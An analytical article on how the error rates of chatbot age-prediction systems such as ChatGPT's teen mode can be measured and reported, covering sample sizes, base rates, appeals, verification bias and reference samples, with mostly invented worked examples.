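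These results do not test OpenAI's age prediction. The script never logged in, so there was no account history to analyse and no account to move into teen mode. OpenAI gives logged-out visitors a more protective version anyway, and the audit looked for blocking, not for milder restrictions. The researchers also collected their data in December 2025 and January 2026, partly or wholly before the rollout, which Panzer (2026) dates to 20 January in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. Whether a chatbot will guess a user's age does not show how well the company's classifier works on its accounts.

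The audit shows that acting on a plain statement of age is technically easy. The researchers instructed a version of Gemini 3 to keep a running estimate of the user's age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. In the single-clue experiments, it ended the chat after 59 of 60 explicit statements. The exception was a sixth-grader, who could already have been 13. So when OpenAI waits for several signals, it is probably choosing to accept more false negatives to avoid false positives.

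### How much can a few accounts prove?

Common Sense Media's testers sent 982 prompts from "several" accounts without triggering teen mode. Age prediction classifies accounts rather than prompts, and every prompt on an account feeds into the same decision. The sample size is therefore the number of accounts, which might be four or eight.

Suppose that the system detects accounts like these with probability p. If the accounts are independent, the chance that it misses all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the detection rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

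upper bound on detection = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five accounts, the bound is about 45 percent. A system that caught 45 percent of such accounts would still miss five out of five about one time in 20, so five misses are not enough to rule it out. The bound falls slowly as the number of accounts grows:

| Independent accounts, none detected | 95% upper bound on detection |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
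| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

Treating each of the 982 prompts as a separate trial would be a mistake. It would give a bound of 0.3 percent and suggest that the system almost never works. To bring the bound below 5 percent, testers need to run 59 accounts and have none detected. More prompts on the same five accounts can make each persona more convincing, but they don't increase the sample size.

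If the five accounts were independent, the system's failure to catch any of them would imply that it misses at least 55 percent of such accounts, far above the leaked 12 percent. At a 12 percent miss rate, the chance of missing all five would be about 1 in 40,000.

However, the Institute's accounts were probably not independent. The same team ran them from the same area with similar personas, and stopped after seven days. If OpenAI's system needs more than a week of activity before it moves anyone, it would have missed every account for that reason, and the accounts after the first would add no information. The bound would then be 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. A shared delay of this kind seems quite likely, because it explains the unbroken run of misses better than bad luck does.

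Even if a team ran 59 suitable accounts for three weeks and none of them moved, the result would apply only to personas, not to real teenagers. Adults write these personas and fill them with clues. Few real teenagers mention locker combinations, summer camp and their exact age in the same week, so a persona should be easier to detect. But a real teenager's account may have months of history, with gaps during school hours and many homework questions before exams, which a tester can't easily fake. Personas could therefore make the system look better or worse than it is, depending on how much weight OpenAI gives to topics and how much to habits. Measuring the false-negative rate for real minors requires a sample of real users whose ages are known.

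Persona tests are better suited to checking specific promises. If OpenAI stated that an account would enter teen mode within two weeks if its user repeatedly claimed to be 13, a handful of test accounts could disprove the claim. A good test would run longer than two weeks, start its accounts at different times and in different places, and include adult personas for comparison. The testers wouldn't need OpenAI's help to read the result, since each account's settings show its age category.

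### Complaints from adults

Neither group ran adult personas on ordinary accounts, so neither measured how often age prediction puts adults in teen mode. The academic audit did include an adult persona, and in the longer chats the five chatbots estimated its age as 18 or over in 149 of 150 checks. But this persona asked for help with a salary negotiation and dinner recipes for a family of four, and adults who are that easy to recognize probably aren't the ones who end up in teen mode.

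The remaining evidence is user complaints. TechRadar reported in January 2026 that adults had been complaining since OpenAI began testing the feature a couple of months earlier. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and teen-related topics may lead the system to misclassify adults, even long-standing subscribers, but it gave no counts. It quoted one Reddit user who threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie, so OpenAI had presumably not asked yet. Threads like this mix people whom the system misclassified with people who dislike the policy. The Character.AI users in PiunikaWeb's November 2025 report are just as hard to count, because some may never have been flagged as minors.

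Complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, because most misclassified adults never complain publicly. Some don't notice the restrictions, some verify their age, and some quit. A few of the people who do complain may be minors whom the system classified correctly. Suppose that 200 adults post about being in teen mode. If one misclassified adult in ten posts, the system has misclassified 2,000 people, but if only one in 100,000 does, it has misclassified 20 million. Out of 700 million adult users, that is either 0.0003 percent or nearly 3 percent.

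A fall in complaints would be just as ambiguous, because OpenAI might have improved the model or Persona's checks might only have become quicker. Complaints are more useful for finding faults in the appeals process that an error rate would not reveal, such as the missing pop-up that kept adults on Character.AI from proving their age.

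## Which error measures and base rates would make a claim checkable?

Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a system classifies correctly. Most accounts belong to adults, so accuracy depends mainly on how the system classifies them. If 10 percent of accounts belong to minors, a company could truthfully report 90 percent accuracy for a system that treats everyone as an adult and identifies no minors.

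To check a claim, an outsider needs the two error rates and the base rate (the share of accounts that belong to minors). The outsider also needs to know which accounts, ages and dates the rates cover.

### One thousand accounts

Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the false-negative rate is 12 percent, which is the most natural reading of the leaked figure. Suppose also that the false-positive rate is 5 percent, which is a pure assumption.

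| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adults | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minors | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

This system classifies 943 accounts correctly, so its accuracy is 94.3 percent, only 4.3 points better than flagging no one. Of the 133 accounts it flags, 88 belong to minors, which gives a positive predictive value of 66 percent. From these same results, a company could truthfully report either that one in three flagged accounts belongs to an adult or that the system misclassifies only one adult in 20.

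The general formula is:

positive predictive value = base rate × (1 − false-negative rate) ÷ [base rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

For the example, that is 0.088 ÷ (0.088 + 0.045), or 0.66.

Now suppose that 72 of the 100 minors gave their real age at sign-up. ChatGPT puts them in teen mode without a prediction, so the model has to find only the other 28 among 928 accounts, a base rate of 3 percent. With the same error rates, it catches 24.6 minors on average and still flags 45 adults, because the number of adults hasn't changed. The positive predictive value drops to 35 percent, so most of the people it flags are now adults. Accuracy is misleading here, because the model scores 94.8 percent while flagging no one would score 97 percent.

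The false-positive rate matters more as minors become rarer. This table keeps the false-negative rate at 12 percent:

| Base rate | Positive predictive value with 5% false positives | Positive predictive value with 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 3% | 35% | 73% |
| 5% | 48% | 82% |
| 10% | 66% | 91% |
| 20% | 81% | 96% |

### How many chatbot users are minors?

The best worldwide estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who are minors comes from dividing one press figure by another. A report on the January rollout, carried by LexisNexis, gave ChatGPT 800 million weekly users. The Decoder put underage users at about 100 million, which would be 12.5 percent. The share would be nearer 9 percent if Engadget is right to call them "teens" and some are 18 or 19. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites a claim that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September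 2026, but nobody has published a matching update for minors.

Surveys give a rough check for the United States. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 44 percent of American adults, or about 117 million people, ever use ChatGPT. For teenagers, EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week* cites Pew figures showing that 36 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds don't use chatbots at all and that 59 percent of the rest use ChatGPT. On those figures, 38 percent of all teenagers, or about 8 million, use ChatGPT, and they make up about 6 percent of its American users. If the 59 percent is instead a share of all teenagers, as survey results are often reported, teenagers make up nearly 10 percent of American users.

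Neither version counts children under 13, whom ChatGPT's terms exclude but who use it anyway. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's own survey, 40 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT among the chatbots they had used. If that share holds for the roughly 37 million Americans of those ages, minors would make up about 11 percent of users. All of these surveys count people who use ChatGPT at all, not weekly accounts, so I wouldn't rely on the differences between them. Ten percent is a reasonable working figure for minors' share of everyone who uses ChatGPT.

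It differs from the prediction model's base rate, which depends on how many minors give an adult's date of birth. No outsider knows that number, so the 3 percent in the example is only a guess at the base rate.

Character.AI's figure has the same gap. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, says in Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* that less than 10 percent of users report being under 18. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the ban on open-ended chat to drive out about 10 percent of the company's 20 million users, probably based on the same self-reports. Character.AI needs no model to identify users who report being under 18, and Anand's figure would be the same if another 2 million minors had lied about their age.

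OpenAI has the stated ages and could publish them. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) already reports that nearly 9 in 10 "teens on ChatGPT" use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI doesn't say there how many teens it counted or how it identified them. If it counted everyone in teen mode, about a third of those "teens" would be adults in the 3 percent example.

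A company that knows its two error rates can also estimate its base rate from the share of accounts it flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

In the first example, the system flags 13.3 percent of accounts, and (0.133 − 0.05) ÷ 0.83 gives 10 percent, the correct share of minors. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction would also let outsiders catch some false claims. A company that reported a 5 percent false-positive rate but flagged only 3 percent of its accounts would have made a mistake somewhere, because it would flag 5 percent even if it had no minors.

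### Which accounts does the rate cover?

Suppose 100 more minors use ChatGPT without logging in. Because they get the more protective version by default, OpenAI could count all 100 as correctly treated and report that it misses 12 minors in 200, or 6 percent. This would halve the false-negative rate without any change to the model. Counting logged-out adults the same way would sharply raise the false-positive rate. A company should therefore report logged-out users separately.

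A disclosure also needs a separate miss rate for new accounts, because the model has little information about them. In the example, nine of the 12 missed minors might be among the 30 whose accounts are less than two weeks old, and three among the other 70. The model would then miss 30 percent of minors on new accounts and about 4 percent on older ones. The overall rate would rise with a rush of sign-ups at the start of a school year and fall during a quiet summer.

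The error rate also depends on whether the company counts accounts or people. If a 15-year-old has one account in teen mode and another in the adult service, a company that counts accounts records one success and one failure. The child's parents would call it a failure, because the child can still use the adult service.

### Errors at the threshold and near the 18th birthday

A company has to publish the share of minors it misses and the share of adults it wrongly restricts, at the threshold it uses and at several thresholds on either side. A regulator could then see how many more adults the company would wrongly restrict if it caught another five of every 100 minors, and could ask why the company hadn't done so.

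A study of a different technology shows why both rates should be reported together. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) tests software that judges whether someone is an adult from a photograph of the back of their hand. At the paper's recommended threshold, only 0.9 percent of minors pass as adults on a single image, but only 48 percent of adults pass. On the 1,000 accounts, a system with these rates would flag 99 of the 100 minors and 468 of the 900 adults, for a positive predictive value of 17 percent.

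In the same results, 6 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds pass as adults, nearly seven times the rate for all minors. Averaging the scores from four images reduces both rates to zero without changing the share of adults who pass, so better evidence can reduce one error without increasing the other.

The 12 missed minors in the worked example could have this distribution (numbers invented):

| Age | Minors | Missed | False-negative rate |
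| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 14 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 15 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 16 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 17 | 20 | 7 | 35% |

The average of 12 percent describes none of these ages well, and it depends on how many minors are of each age. If half of the minors were 17 and the rest were spread evenly over the younger ages, the same model would miss about 21 percent. Two companies with equally good models could therefore publish very different rates if one has older teenage users.

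The false-positive rate for adults also needs to be broken down by age. Suppose 300 of the 900 adults are 18 to 25, and the model flags 39 of them but only six of the 600 older adults. The overall false-positive rate is still 5 percent, but it is 13 percent for the young adults and 1 percent for the rest. ChatGPT has many young adult users. Quartz reports that, in an OpenAI study of messages from users who had given their age, people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. Their share of users may differ, because heavy users send more messages, but the figure suggests that a test sample made up mostly of 45-year-olds would make the false-positive rate look much too low.

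Errors concentrate near the threshold because a small mistake there is enough to put someone on the wrong side. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that estimation from biometric data might in the worst case put a typical 17-year-old at 20 or over, or at 13 or 14. Mistaking a 17-year-old for a 14-year-old doesn't change a yes-or-no decision at 18, but an estimate of 20 gives a minor the adult service. Developers often describe these systems by their average error in years, which doesn't distinguish between these two mistakes.

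*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) gives more detail than usual about the limits of its error rates. It tests software that compares a face with the age a person has declared and sends suspicious cases to a human operator. The paper gives error rates for the whole population and notes that they would be higher in a narrow window of ages around the cutoff. It also reports results with the smallest safety margin that keeps the fraud-relevant error at or below 1 percent, and notes that this margin was chosen using the test data itself. Company claims can have the same problem, because a threshold chosen to look good on one sample will usually do somewhat worse on the next. The remedy is to fix the threshold first and then measure the errors on accounts that were not used to choose it.

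Academic research hasn't supplied these numbers either. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications on age assurance for children, from 2020 to February 2026. They observe that none reports how often a system is wrong about a 15-year-old, which is the first thing a parent or regulator would ask. Researchers evaluate systems in aggregate, but services enforce a decision at one age. Ma and colleagues want error rates for each age band at the threshold the service uses.

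The review's finding covers only the English-language publications its search retrieved, and one researcher did the main screening. An OpenAI model extracted data from the publications, though two researchers then checked all 1,445 entries and left 96.7 percent of them unchanged. The review doesn't prove that nobody has measured errors at age 15, and it cites government tests of facial software as evidence that error varies across adolescence. But a company can't justify withholding its error rates by claiming that outsiders can look them up in the literature.

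### Smaller groups and smaller samples

If 50 of the 900 adults write in a language that the model handles badly, and it flags 10 of them, their false-positive rate is 20 percent, against 4 percent for the other 850, and the overall rate is still 5 percent. Such a gap is plausible for a system that uses topics and hours of use. School timetables and exam subjects differ between countries, so a pattern that identifies teenagers in Ohio may not identify them in Jakarta. Error rates could also differ by sex if boys and girls use chatbots for different things. An adult with an intellectual disability might write in a way that the model associates with children, and might also find it harder to complete an ID check.

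A company should publish both error rates by language, country, sex and disability where the law allows. Disability is the hardest, because most services don't know which of their users are disabled and many countries restrict the collection of such data. A company may have to rely on volunteers.

The hand-image paper compared light, medium and dark skin and found no significant difference. However, its measure summarises how well the scores separate adults from minors over a range of strict thresholds, and doesn't give the error rate at the threshold in use. "No significant difference" can also mean that the test had too few people to detect one.

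For that reason, every rate should come with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a company misses 12 minors in a sample of 100, the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 20 percent. With 120 misses in 1,000, it runs from 10 to 14 percent. The invented 35 percent for 17-year-olds came from only 20 people, so its interval runs from 18 to 57 percent, which is too wide to show more than that the model misses quite a few of them. A company that wants to report rates for single years of age needs hundreds of minors at each age. Even a perfect score needs an interval, because zero errors among 50 teenagers would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent.

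### How long does detection take?

OpenAI said in October 2026 that a prediction can take up to two weeks. If the false-negative rate were measured after three months, identifying a minor on day 89 would count as a success.

If two systems each catch 88 of 100 minors within 90 days, both have a false-negative rate of 12 percent on day 90, even if one finds the 88 after a day and the other after 60 days. Over the 90 days, the 100 minors spend a total of 1,168 days in the adult service with the faster system and 6,360 days with the slower one, more than five times as long.

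An average detection time would not solve this, because it would leave out the 12 minors whom the system never finds. A better disclosure would be the share of minors still treated as adults after one day, one week, two weeks, one month and three months. Parents could then see how long they would need to cover the gap themselves.

Developers of other systems already test something similar. *A-GE* (2026), a paper on estimating age from the way people move, varies how long the software tracks a person's movement and trains separate models for minimum ages from 14 to 21. Collecting many more sensor readings per second changed the results only modestly, and the researchers concluded that performance depends more on how the motion unfolds over time than on the number of readings. I don't know whether this carries over to chatbots. If it does, 500 messages in one week would reveal less about a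 user's age than 500 messages over a school term, and a company would have to report both how long a user had held an account and how heavily they had used it.

A false-negative rate also needs a date and a model version, because OpenAI keeps refining its model. When the rate changes, outsiders will want to know whether the model, the threshold or the mix of users changed. OpenAI can determine this by running the old and new versions on the same accounts.

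### A small monthly error adds up

Because OpenAI updates its predictions, an adult can be flagged by mistake more than once. Suppose that the model has a 1 percent chance of flagging any given adult each month. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is:

1 − 0.99^12 = 11.4 percent

About 102 of the 900 adults would be falsely flagged at least once in a year, although only nine would be flagged in any one month. A company could truthfully advertise the monthly rate of 1 percent.

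The months are probably not independent, because people's habits persist. At the other extreme, the model might flag the same nine adults every month, which would make the yearly figure 1 percent too. Something in between seems most likely. Suppose 5 percent of adults use ChatGPT much as teenagers do and each has a 20 percent chance of being flagged in a given month, while other adults have none. The monthly average is still 1 percent, but the yearly figure is 4.7 percent, or 42 people. Outsiders can't work out which case applies from the monthly rate, but the company can count how many adults it has flagged at least once in a year.

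Repeated predictions also help to catch minors, but the benefit is limited because a 17-year-old who writes like an adult in March will probably do so in April. Hardly any minors would escape for long if the model had an independent 88 percent chance of catching each one every month. A later prediction can also move a minor from teen mode into the adult service, so a count of minors "ever caught" would overstate the model's success. The better figure for minors is how many are in the adult service at a given time.

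Birthdays create another error that a one-off test would miss. When a 17-year-old in teen mode turns 18, a correct classification becomes a false positive. OpenAI takes the account out of teen mode if it has a verified date of birth, or if ChatGPT determines that the user is now an adult. A user without a verified date therefore depends on the model detecting a change that may not show in their behavior.

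### Before and after an appeal

The whole system's errors differ from the prediction's errors because some people verify their age afterwards. In the earlier example, the model flagged 45 adults and 88 minors. Suppose that 30 of those adults verify their age and leave teen mode, the other 15 can't or won't, and 10 of the minors try to verify with a selfie, of whom four pass.

| | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
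| --- | --- | --- |
| After the prediction | 12 of 100 (12%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| After appeals | 16 of 100 (16%) | 15 of 900 (1.7%) |

Appeals reduced the share of adults misclassified as minors but increased the share of minors misclassified as adults. A company could make its system look more accurate by reporting the false negative rate from before appeals (12 percent) and the false positive rate from after them (1.7 percent), although the system would not have achieved both rates at either stage.

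OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified, which could distort the error rates further. If it measured errors only on the accounts still subject to prediction, it would find 15 flagged adults among 870 and report a false-positive rate of 1.7 percent for the model, even though the model hadn't improved. Its count of prediction errors would also omit the four minors who passed the selfie check, though they would still be using the adult service.

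The success rate of appeals can't replace either error rate. In this example, 34 of 40 appeals succeed, or 85 percent. That figure leaves out the adults who never appealed, and four of the 34 successes are new errors.

A company should also report how many flagged adults had a way to appeal, since verification isn't open to every ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's current help page, the mobile apps display the "Verify age" option even to users who can't use it. OpenAI could record such an adult as having chosen to stay in teen mode. Ma and colleagues suggest that researchers record who was refused, what they lost as a result, how long they took to regain access, and whether they could do so without an adult's help. They wrote the last item with children in mind. A 13-year-old mistaken for someone under a service's minimum age may have no way to appeal if doing so requires an adult's help.

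### How good is good enough?

The acceptable error rate for an age check depends on the consequences. Ma and colleagues propose describing every age check in four parts: the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that follows. Of the 251 such processes they found in the literature, only 63 percent specified all four parts. Researchers left out the decision most often.

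ChatGPT uses a model to evaluate its evidence, which is a user's stated age and record of use. The claim is that the user may be under 18, and the decision is to restrict some content. Character.AI makes much the same claim from similar evidence, but it decides to take away open-ended chat. A positive predictive value of 66 percent might therefore be tolerable at ChatGPT but not at Character.AI. Ma and colleagues argue that designers should start from the decision, work out what claim it requires, and only then choose the evidence and the technology. A company that followed this order would have to decide how many errors of each kind it could accept before it knew how many its model made. It could also publish those limits so that outsiders could compare the results with them.

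The review also points out that a claim such as "over 18" doesn't show how the user's age was established. ChatGPT treats 867 accounts in the example as adult. Some of those users may have shown a passport or passed a selfie check, but most have probably only typed a date of birth that the model didn't flag. The 12 missed minors are presumably nearly all in that last group. If OpenAI published the size of each group and its false-negative rate, a parent could tell how much of the system's protection depends on the model and how much on documents.

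## How can errors be measured when users' true ages are unknown?

A company can measure both error rates only on a reference sample, meaning accounts whose users' ages it knows independently of its prediction. Appeals provide some of these ages, but almost none for minors treated as adults, who have little reason to report the mistake.

### What appeals leave out

Suppose that a company predicts ages for 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to minors. It misses 120 of the minors and flags 450 of the 9,000 adults. Sixty percent of those adults, or 270 people, verify their age and leave teen mode. The other 180 put up with the restrictions or quit, and no minor tries to verify. If the company assumes that the remaining flagged accounts all belong to minors and the unflagged ones all belong to adults, it gets these figures:

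| | True figure | Company's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults flagged | 450 | 270 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 3% |
| Minors flagged | 880 | 1,060 |
| Minors missed | 120 | 0 |
| False-negative rate | 12% | 0% |

The company could publish the figures in the right-hand column in good faith. If verification were easier and all 450 adults completed it, the company would get the correct false-positive rate, but it still wouldn't know about any of the 120 missed minors.

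Statisticians call this partial verification bias. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, describe how it arises in medicine when doctors send most patients with a positive test result for a definitive check, but few with a negative result. The definitive check may be a biopsy, which doctors are reluctant to order for a patient who seems healthy. Medical researchers have known about the bias for decades and still run into it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

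*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan therefore missed five cancers out of 55, a false-negative rate of 9 percent. But scaling up the normal scans from 40 patients to 400 gives about 50 missed cancers, and scaling up the abnormal scans from 75 patients to 100 gives about 67 detected cancers. The false-negative rate is then 50 out of 117, or 43 percent.

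*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes a test seem to miss fewer sick patients and raise more false alarms than it does. The company in the example also underestimates its misses, but it underestimates its false alarms too, because when flagged adults never verify their age, it counts them as minors instead of leaving them out.

A company could use the same scaling if it checked some of the accounts it had not flagged, but the result might depend on a handful of people. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected false-negative rate would have been 13 percent instead of 43. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test in which the corrected detection rate was 100 percent. A single missed case would have reduced that to 70 percent.

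The company in the example would have the same trouble, since only about one in 72 of its 8,670 unflagged accounts belongs to a minor. If it checked 400 of them at random, it could easily find as few as two minors or as many as ten. It would estimate a false-negative rate of about 5 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. To find 100 missed minors, it would have to check about 7,200 accounts.

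The correction doesn't work on appeals. It assumes that only the test result affects who gets the definitive check, but flagged adults are much more likely to verify than flagged minors. Everyone who verified in the example was an adult, so the correction would count all 1,330 flagged accounts as belonging to adults. The company therefore has to choose which accounts to check instead of waiting for volunteers.

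### What the share of flagged accounts reveals

A company always knows what share of its accounts it flags, and it can publish that figure without knowing anyone's age. The formula in the previous section that turns this share into a base rate is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from a simpler relation:

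share flagged = base rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

In the example, that is 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.3 percent. But a system that detects only half of the minors and flags 9.2 percent of the adults also flags 13.3 percent of accounts. With one equation and two unknown error rates, many pairs fit:

| Minors detected | Adults flagged |
| --- | --- |
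| 100% | 3.7% |
| 88% | 5% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 50% | 9.2% |
| 13.3% | 13.3% |

A system with the error rates in the last row does no better than flagging accounts at random. An outsider therefore can't judge how accurate a system is from the share of accounts it flags, even if they know exactly how many minors use the service.

It can still expose some false claims. The company that relied on appeals would report a 3 percent false-positive rate. If 10 percent of accounts belong to minors, a system with that rate would have to detect 106 percent of the minors to flag 13.3 percent of accounts. Edwards and colleagues advise researchers to discard such impossible combinations. However, the outsider needs a base rate from another source, such as a survey, because the company's own count of 1,060 minors comes from the same appeals and is consistent with the wrong figure.

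In theory, data from a second country with a different share of minors could identify the error rates. Suppose that minors hold 20 percent of accounts there and the system flags 21.6 percent of all accounts. If the system works equally well in both countries, only a miss rate of 12 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent fit the data from both. But if the false-positive rate in the second country were 7 percent, the system would flag 23.2 percent of accounts there, and the same calculation would give an impossible detection rate of 102 percent. A company's error rates probably differ between countries, so this method can't replace a reference sample.

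### Accounts with known ages

The easiest accounts to test are those of teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up. OpenAI could run its model on these accounts with the stated age hidden and count how many it flagged as minors. But the model is meant to find minors who claim to be adults, and they may use ChatGPT differently, for instance because they want the content that teen mode restricts. Teen mode may also change how the honest teenagers use ChatGPT, since it can send them to Study Mode. If the model missed 5 percent of the honest teenagers and 40 percent of those who claimed to be adults, the miss rate measured by this test would be 5 percent.

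Parent-linked accounts have a similar bias because they come from families that supervise their children's use. If a teenager also has a secret account, the sample would include only the supervised one. A link is also weaker evidence than a document. Ma and colleagues point out that when a parent authorizes a child's access, the process has to establish their relationship as well as an age.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by paying a panel of adults and teenagers who already use ChatGPT, checking their ages from documents, and asking them to look up their age category in the account settings. This wouldn't require OpenAI's cooperation. The researchers would also have to ask which date of birth each teenager had given, because they can learn little about the model from accounts with a teenager's date of birth. Teenagers who hide their use of ChatGPT from their parents would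 be unlikely to join a panel that requires a parent's permission.

The company could instead invite randomly chosen users to verify their ages, whether or not it had flagged them. Random selection keeps the company from influencing who is invited, but users can still ignore the invitation. Suppose the company invites all 8,670 unflagged users in the example, and half of the adults respond but only one in ten of the minors. It finds 12 minors among the 4,287 people who respond. Applying that proportion to all 8,670 gives an estimate of about 24 missed minors and a false-negative rate below 3 percent, when the true rate is 12 percent. The company could conclude only that the rate lies between 1 percent, if none of the people who ignored the invitation are minors, and 83 percent, if all of them are.

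Compulsory verification would narrow that range a lot. Suppose all 8,670 users have to verify, and 200 adults and half of the 120 minors abandon their accounts instead. The company finds 60 minors and doesn't know the ages of the 260 people who left, so the false-negative rate is between 6 and 27 percent.

### Who has to verify in Italy?

Italy may come closest to this arrangement. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says the law requires users in "some locations" to verify their age before they continue using ChatGPT, and it names only Italy. Users in Italy who see a required notice must verify by its deadline, or OpenAI deactivates their accounts. To recover a deactivated account, adults verify their age themselves, while users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to do it (OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*).

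OpenAI doesn't say whether every account in Italy gets the notice. The 60-day rule quoted in PC Gamer's *Following Discord's suit, OpenAI will also predict your age* doesn't settle this, because it covers users who have been "prompted" but doesn't define that group.

The legal history suggests, but does not establish, a broad requirement. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, set conditions for ChatGPT's return to the country in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Everyone connecting from Italy, including existing users, had to pass an age gate based on a declared age. OpenAI also had to submit a plan for age verification that would keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent. Keeping out a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 requires some check on people who claim to be adults. OpenAI could verify everyone, or predict ages and verify only the people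 it flags.

Italy is useful as a reference sample only if everyone there must verify their age. OpenAI could then count the minors among accounts that its model had treated as adult, which it can hardly do anywhere else. If only flagged users must verify, the evidence would be one-sided, as it is with appeals. Even a complete Italian sample would describe only Italian users, with Italian school hours and exams.

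OpenAI would also have to save each account's score from before the check, because it stops running age prediction on accounts that verify through Persona. Deactivated accounts in Italy may be an exception. They can regain access through a separate check with the payments company Stripe, which doesn't change the age status that ChatGPT uses for teen mode. If OpenAI learns from Stripe which of these accounts needed a guardian, it could compare that with the age category it had already assigned.

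### Errors in the age check itself

A selfie check also estimates age, so using it as the reference adds its own errors. Suppose the check mistakes 2 percent of adults for minors and 10 percent of minors for adults (invented figures), and all 8,670 unflagged users take it. It would correctly identify 108 of the 120 minors but also mistake 171 adults for minors. The company would count 279 missed minors, and its false-negative rate would appear to be 24 percent. Because nearly all unflagged users are adults, even a small error rate among them can produce more misidentified adults than there are real minors.

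Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas that correct for an imperfect reference test. For this example, the correction amounts to:

true number of minors = (279 − 0.02 × 8,670) ÷ (1 − 0.02 − 0.10) = 120

This works only if the company knows how often the selfie check is wrong. If it believed that the check mistook 3 percent of adults for minors instead of 2 percent, it would calculate 22 missed minors and estimate a false-negative rate of 2 percent. If it believed 1 percent, it would calculate 216 missed minors and estimate a rate of 20 percent.

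According to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, methods of this kind also work only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. That seems doubtful for 17-year-olds, since those who write like adults may also look like adults. If so, the selfie check would repeat some of the prediction's errors instead of revealing them.

Checking documents for the whole sample would be better. Asking for an ID only when a selfie suggests that someone is under 18 would correct the results for the 171 adults but miss the 12 minors who passed. Minors without an ID could have a parent or guardian confirm their age.

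### How many people would a sample need?

*Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives the usual formula. For a rate *p*, a margin of error *E* and 95 percent confidence, it comes to:

people needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Fixing a 12 percent false-negative rate within one point takes about 4,100 minors. A false-positive rate of 1 percent needs a finer margin, and fixing it within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 adults. A company that draws accounts at random has to check more people than this, because it can't choose minors in advance. The last column assumes that 10 percent of accounts belong to minors:

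| Rate and margin | People needed | Random accounts to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False negatives, 12% ± 2 points | 1,000 minors | 10,100 |
| False negatives, 12% ± 1 point | 4,100 minors | 40,600 |
| False positives, 5% ± 0.5 points | 7,300 adults | 8,100 |
| False positives, 1% ± 0.2 points | 9,500 adults | 10,600 |

If only 3 percent of the accounts that claim to be adult belong to minors, finding 4,100 of those minors would take about 135,000 checks. A panel could be smaller because it can recruit teenagers directly. If 28 of every 100 minors give an adult's date of birth, as in the previous section's invented example, a panel would need about 14,600 teenagers to include 4,100 who had done so.

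These figures are for simple random samples. Children from the same family or school tend to behave alike, so a sample recruited through families or schools would have to be larger. A larger sample would still not account for minors who refuse to take part.

A company can do fewer checks by verifying suspicious accounts more often than others, as long as it sets each account's chance of being checked. If it checks half of the accounts just below the threshold and one in 50 of the rest, each missed minor it finds near the threshold counts as two, and each one it finds among the rest counts as 50. Arifin and Yusof describe medical corrections that use such weights. The estimate would have the instability that Cronin and Vickers found, since finding one extra minor in the lightly checked group would add 50 to it.

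A validation study with too few adults can make an estimate unreliable, just as one with too few minors can. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in a survey (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The researchers corrected this figure with a validation study that included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The true share could therefore have been close to zero or near 10 percent, mostly because the validation study included so few uninfected people.

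### Consent and the minors in the sample

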